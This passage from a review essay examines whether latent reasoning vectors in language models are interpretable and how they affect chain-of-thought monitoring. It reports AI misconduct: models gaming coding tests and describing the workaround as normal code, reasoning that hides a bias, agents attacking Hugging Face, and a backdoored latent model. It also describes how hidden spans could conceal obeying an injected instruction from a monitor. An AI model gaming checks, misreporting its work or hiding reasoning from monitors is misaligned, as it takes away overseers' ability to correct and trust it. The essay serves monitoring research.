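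These tests change the question, which changes every vector at once. They show that a number in the projections tracks the right calculation, but they don't show that the model uses that number later. Dilgren and Wiegreffe state that their evidence is correlational. They cite an earlier study of CODI by Cywiński and colleagues that comes closer to a causal test. That study used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another, and confirmed that the model needs the intermediate results.

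### Intervening on the stored vectors

Chang, Bai and colleagues (June 2026) also change the vectors directly. They study Coconut and CODI on larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again with six latent steps. They measure how often the answer changes and how much the log-probability of the target answer rises or falls.

| Change | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
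| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector towards an answer-supporting one | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector by a gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use another problem's latent vectors | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use another problem's written chain | 95.0% | −4.51 |

They conclude that latent vectors are faithful encodings of reasoning steps and that the early ones are "causal hubs". The table doesn't support this very well. Nearly nine in ten answers stay the same when the model loses all its latent vectors. Keeping the first vector prevents about 19% of the changes, roughly what we would expect if all six vectors mattered equally.

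The targeted edits show that an early vector can influence the answer. But the gradient step is calculated to make the correct answer more likely, so it should work on almost any input that affects the output. To test whether a vector that decodes as "8 × 4 = 32" influences the answer because it represents that equation, the edit would have to be based on the decoded text.

The most informative result is that transplanting latent vectors from another problem changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing the vectors altogether. If the model relied on the vectors' content, another problem's vectors should mislead it, as another problem's written chain clearly does. This suggests that, for most of these problems, having some latent vectors in place mattered more than what they contained. Chang, Bai and colleagues instead emphasise that 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the model in the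 donor problem's direction, compared with 30.0% for written chains. If this means that the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what chance would produce.

They also use their findings to improve accuracy. Moving latent vectors towards the output of the linear map raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score with Coconut from 50.4% to 51.9%. Across all their methods, gains on mathematics ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. They say they chose the settings on a validation set, but the accuracies they report for it are identical to the test results, so some of these small gains may come from tuning on the test problems.

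### The argument that latent tokens are placeholders

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025) concludes the opposite, that Coconut's latent tokens are mostly placeholders. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, giving each model five latent tokens, and then interfered with the models' reasoning on other tasks.

The perturbation tests used a linear classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. The tests made the smallest change to each vector that would lower the classifier's score, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's response changed as intended. For harmful requests, this meant getting the model to comply. Perturbing written reasoning worked 50% of the time on Llama 3 and 58% on Llama 2, while perturbing latent tokens worked 5% and 0% of the time. Qwen 2.5 showed little difference, at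 12% and 10%. Almost no perturbation worked on Falcon 3, even when applied to every token it generated. In a similar test aimed at changing the model's personality, written reasoning was much easier to steer than latent tokens on all four models.

They also swapped reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap.

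| Model | Written chain | Swapped | Latent tokens | Swapped | Answers changed, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping written chains changed 53–75% of answers. Some of these changes may come from copying, because a written chain often names the option it supports. A model that copies the letter from an unrelated question would be right about a quarter of the time, which is close to the scores for Llama 2 and Falcon. The latent results are easier to interpret. Swapping lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points, so the models can't have depended much on vectors specific to the question.

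The shortcut experiments test whether Coconut training encourages a model to exploit superficial patterns. For MMLU, the researchers made option C correct in about 75% of the training examples. Afterwards, about 70% of Llama 3's wrong answers were C, up from about 30%. For HotpotQA, they added a passage to the training input that contained a lot of material about the correct answer but didn't state it. Accuracy approached 100% when the test passage favoured the correct answer, but dropped to 13% without the passage and nearly to zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

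*Do Latent Tokens Think?* attributes the shortcuts to the latent tokens. On HotpotQA, errors that followed the passage rose from 20% after the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, to almost 100% from the second epoch, when latent tokens were introduced. But the model had also seen the biased data twice by then. The experiments don't include a model trained with written reasoning for as long on the same data, and such a model might well have learned the same shortcuts.

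### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement between *Do Latent Tokens Think?* and Dilgren and Wiegreffe comes from the choice of tasks. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* trained its models on ProntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that latent tokens contribute nothing. It then tested them on harmful requests, personality and general knowledge. The latent tokens had never learned to help with those tasks, so it isn't surprising that they didn't matter. The strongest evidence for readable steps comes from models trained and tested on arithmetic.

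The perturbation tests also make an uneven comparison, because the latent condition changes five positions while a written chain usually has many more. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* suggests that the influence of latent steps fades when the model starts writing. If so, failing to steer the text doesn't prove that the vectors carried no information.

The disagreement between Chang, Bai and colleagues and the placeholder study is mainly about interpretation. Differences in the tasks don't explain it, because the measurements are quite similar. Swapping latent vectors changed 2.5% of answers in one study and 8–23% in the other. Chang, Bai and colleagues put more weight on similarities between latent and written hidden states, and on edits designed to change the answer.

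Chang, Bai and colleagues' small effects are harder to reconcile with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's large ones, since both studies involve arithmetic. Larger models may solve more of these problems without intermediate steps. The training method may matter too. Even at 1B, averaged vectors lowered the Llama model's score by 25.0 points with CODI but only 5.8 with Coconut. Neither explanation is certain, because Chang, Bai and colleagues don't break down their intervention results by model or method, and the two studies damaged the vectors in different ways.

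"Placeholder" fairly describes the latent tokens on the logic puzzles and in the swapping experiments, but not those of the 1B CODI model on arithmetic. That model loses nearly half its accuracy without its own vectors, which often contain the expected intermediate results.

### Applying the tests to mixed traces

All three studies examine models that reason entirely in latent vectors, using five or six before the answer. Coconut produces traces that mix latent vectors with text partway through training, and Hao and colleagues printed a few on ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that even there the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning.

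In the mixed systems of the previous sections, the text around the latent spans gives the model another source for the same information. Switch, for example, usually still reached the right answer without its latent steps. HybridAgent depends more on its latent spans, but it did almost as well when the nearest words replaced the vectors. Its pseudo-text has therefore passed a stricter test than any reading of Coconut's vectors. Li and colleagues project LaTER's latent states onto words only as a diagnostic.

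Surrounding text also helps a decoder guess. Suppose Jerry's trace reads "8 × 2 = 16", then has a latent span, then continues "16 + 32 = 48". Anyone who sees both equations can fill in "8 × 4 = 32" without decoding anything. A fair control would give the second decoder the question and all the visible text that the first one receives, and withhold only the vectors. Hiding the text after the span from both decoders would be better still. If the model then wrote "16 + 36 = 52", a decoder that had recovered the 36 from the span alone would have found the model's actual mistake.

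The method of proposing and testing steps will be harder to transfer. It relies on arithmetic with a few known operations and on starting numbers that appear in the question. An agent's numbers may come from a search result, and the spans that LaTER compresses during training contain a plan, which has no numerical result to check. Longer traces are also a problem, because the recovery rate fell quickly between two steps and five.

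Mixed traces make it easier to test whether a latent span influences what follows, because the effect should show up in the next visible line. One could run Jerry's problem with 3 hours of practice per game, copy the latent span from that run into the original trace, and let the model continue. If it writes "16 + 24 = 40", it took the 24 from the span. If it writes "16 + 32 = 48", it recomputed the 32 from the question, and even a perfect decoding of the span wouldn't explain that line.

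## What a monitor can still read in a mixed trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could rerun a model with altered questions until they worked out what a latent step contained, but someone overseeing a working agent usually has to judge each trace as it arrives. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning for signs of error or misconduct. When an automated monitor flags a trace, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

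### The case for keeping reasoning in words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) gives two reasons why such monitoring can work. The first, necessity, is that an ordinary transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down, so an elaborate plan has to pass through text. Because the model was pretrained on human writing, it probably uses those words in roughly their normal sense. The second, propensity, is that models often explain themselves even when they don't have to. For example, they have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flawed test.

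Latent steps weaken the first reason, because a long argument could in principle fit inside a single latent span. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists latent architectures among the threats to monitoring, but leaves open whether hybrids could preserve part of monitoring's value. It recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing an architecture.

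Some evidence suggests that the text is worth preserving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a monitor, answers questions about what another model did. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026) that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

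### When the words leave out the reason

The usual reply is that written reasoning isn't always faithful. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained 1B Llama models to rely on hints such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted a model as relying on a hint if adding the hint changed its answer to the hinted one.

In arithmetic, a monitor could often tell from the written chain that a hint had driven the answer. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of hint-driven cases, compared with 4% of the others. In multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the clearest sign of a mismatch was that the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, but this happened in only 26% of hint-driven cases, compared with 7% of the others. Mismatches are harder to spot in these questions because a model can find a plausible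 argument for almost any everyday answer, whereas a sum has only one result.

OpenAI found something similar in a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. When Astra used a workaround to game some coding tasks, it often described the workaround as normal code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate.

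*Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that written chains are incomplete. Their value depends on how much more a monitor catches with the text than without it, which varies by task.

### Hiding a sum and hiding a goal

Suppose an agent has to book a pleasant hotel for three nights. It reads a travel page, reasons for 130 words and recommends the Harbour Hotel. A latent span replaces 13 of those words, so 90% of the trace is still text.

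In one version, the missing words are "Three nights at £84 is £252, and the £20 booking fee makes £272." The monitor can see the price and the fee on the page and redo the sum. If the agent then tells the user the stay costs £262, the monitor can catch the mistake.

In the other version, they are "This page tells assistants to recommend the Harbour Hotel, so I'll choose it." The visible text correctly says that the hotel is near the station and has good reviews. A monitor that also reads the travel page might notice the instruction, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had obeyed it or would have picked the Harbour anyway. If the user had asked for the cheapest hotel, the prices might have contradicted the choice, as the working contradicted the answer in the arithmetic tests.

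The share of words kept is the same in both versions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility and coverage separately, where coverage is roughly whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. This improves on word share, but the second trace might still score well because its stated reasons are enough to justify the recommendation. A more direct test would be to plant the instruction in half of the runs and measure how often a monitor can tell which runs it influenced. The test would be run first with the span in words and then with it in vectors.

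The share can also be high when there is little to read, since every token in a short chain may be an ordinary word. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's lower monitorability to shorter chains that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and some are empty or nearly empty.

### Monitors tested on mixed and latent traces

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a monitor catches misconduct in a soft-token trace or in one that mixes text with latent steps. In the closest experiment, a test of HybridAgent by Zou and colleagues, a monitor predicts whether the agent's answer is correct. The monitor is given the question, the visible text, the tool calls and their results, but not the latent spans.

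The test uses 560 mathematics problems. The weak monitor is GPT-4o-mini, tested only on MATH-500, and the strong one is GPT-5.6-Luna. Each monitor is scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | HybridAgent, 8B | Text agent, 8B | HybridAgent, 14B | Text agent, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
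| Weak monitor, AUROC | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| Strong monitor, AUROC | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| First visible error located | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Key steps per 100 visible tokens | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Hiding some of HybridAgent's reasoning didn't make its wrong answers harder to spot. Zou and colleagues say that its AUROC stays within 0.022 of the text agents', but their table shows it ahead by up to 0.068.

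It is less clear how much the monitors relied on the trace. The strong monitor can solve many of these problems itself, and there is no baseline in which a monitor sees only the question and the final answer. In the error-location test, the monitor looks for the first mistake in the visible text, so a mistake made in a latent span counts only where it appears in that text. The higher density of key steps is partly due to the shorter text. Multiplying density by average length gives roughly 2.2 visible key steps per problem for the 8B HybridAgent and 3.4 for its text counterpart.

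In another of their tests, which does include a baseline, GPT-4o-mini tried to predict the agent's own answer from the visible reasoning, with the final answer removed. Seeing this text raised agreement by 0.25 for the 8B HybridAgent and 0.17 for the text agent. The visible text therefore contains information about the answer, although HybridAgent sometimes restates a latent result in words, which would make the answer easy to predict.

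All of this concerns wrong answers in mathematics, which are more like the hidden sum than the hidden goal. Zou and colleagues also didn't give the monitor the pseudo-text, so it is unknown whether reading the latent spans would have helped.

Ferreira and colleagues tested monitors on behaviour that a developer might want to catch, but in models whose reasoning is all text or all latent. The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint, without seeing the model's answer without the hint. The table shows AUROC for monitors trained on labelled examples. SVAMP and SIQA are the test sets that the monitors hadn't trained on, and the GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported drops.

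| What the monitor reads | GSM8K (arithmetic) | SVAMP (arithmetic) | ECQA (everyday questions) | SIQA (social questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CODI's answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI's latent steps, projected onto words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI's internal activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

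In arithmetic, projecting the latent steps onto words gives the monitor most of the benefit of a written chain, though much of the gain disappears on the new test set. On everyday questions, the written chain does not help the monitor. The last row uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. It needs no readable text and performs best of the methods used on CODI.

SIM-CoT's decoder didn't improve monitoring on either task, and on everyday questions it ended up repeating "People". So training the latent vectors to match written steps doesn't guarantee that a monitor can use the decoder's output.

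Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to internals matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. The evidence comes from one small base model, with hints that always gave the correct answer. More importantly, the monitors in the table were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. An off-the-shelf language model given only a description of hint reliance scored 0.88 on the written arithmetic chains. A monitor that reads text therefore doesn't need the labelled examples that a probe or a classifier of code traces would need.

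*Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies a Coconut-style model with a backdoor, trained to misbehave when certain markers appear in the input. With both markers present, 43.7% of its answers were moral with two latent steps but only 12.4% with six, so the latent steps seem to contribute to the misbehaviour. Ferreira and colleagues report that a probe on the latent vectors detects the misaligned reasoning even when the output looks aligned. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to train the probe on.

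### What each design leaves on the page

The table lists what a monitor would find in the main designs, and what it would need to read the rest.

| Design | On the page | Tool for the rest | Tested on the model's own latent steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Assorted | Code numbers, then most of the working | Codebook decoder, which also sees the prompt | No published result |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | Code numbers and the answer | Decoder from a text-reading model | A few examples, no accuracy figure |
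| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Up to 128 codes, then a response in words | None | – |
| Soft Thinking | The top word at each step, then the answer | Saved list of words and weights | In part, by swapping in the top word at single steps |
| Mixture of Inputs, HRPO | Every sampled word | Saved weights | No published result |
| Compressed Chain of Thought | The answer | None | – |
| MUX | The answer | Vocabulary projection | Yes, finding about two thirds of a step's tokens |
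| Coconut, CODI | The answer | Vocabulary projection and a search for known solutions | Yes, for 65–93% of correct arithmetic answers |
| CoLT | Decoded equations and the answer | Built-in decoder | Yes, since the model continues from the decoded text |
| LightThinker, HybridThinker | All the working, if the program logs it | None for the memory tokens | – |
| LaTER | Nearly all text, after a latent opening | Vocabulary projection | Only as a diagnostic |
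| HybridAgent | Tool calls, key steps and other text | Nearest-word lookup | Yes, on mathematics |

A "yes" in the last column means that the tool recovered something relevant, which is a lower standard than helping a monitor catch misconduct. For example, Li and colleagues found that LaTER's early latent states often project to empty strings or line breaks, which give a monitor no text to read. They take this as a sign that the vectors haven't drifted arbitrarily, because the model seems to be approaching a natural stopping point.

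Designs that need no decoder, such as models that train on soft tokens but reason in ordinary text when deployed, are the easiest to monitor. If a developer wants latent steps, Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some for information that a monitor needs and supervising those steps directly.

### What developers say now

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, says that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. The company calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research, but says it also needs ways to audit alignment without reading the chain. It justifies releasing Astra by saying that the model violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

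The system card adds that the gap in monitorability narrows when Astra writes longer chains of thought. OpenAI says it won't let monitorability fall further than a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment generalizes, but it doesn't specify the limit.

Press reports have linked Astra to a less readable architecture. Kahn, following an earlier report in The Information, states that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. A looped model passes each token's vectors through the same layers more than once before producing the next word. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice.

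A looped model can still write a chain of thought, with extra computation before each word, as Raschka explains. OpenAI's own monitors read Astra's chain of thought. Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer, but this isn't true in general.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By comparison, a run of 100 latent steps multiplies the depth between written words by about 100. Pachocki agrees that monitorability is getting worse, but says the reasons don't depend on changes in architecture. Several experts Kahn interviewed worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

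There appears to be no public documentation of a deployed frontier model that reasons in soft tokens, learned codes or fed-back hidden states. Users might not notice if one did. OpenAI, for example, has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model, according to Raschka. Zou and colleagues present such secrecy as an advantage of HybridAgent, because only the provider holds the component needed to read the latent spans. The provider can therefore monitor the full trace, and there is no hidden text to leak. Outside investigators would need the provider's cooperation to read those spans.
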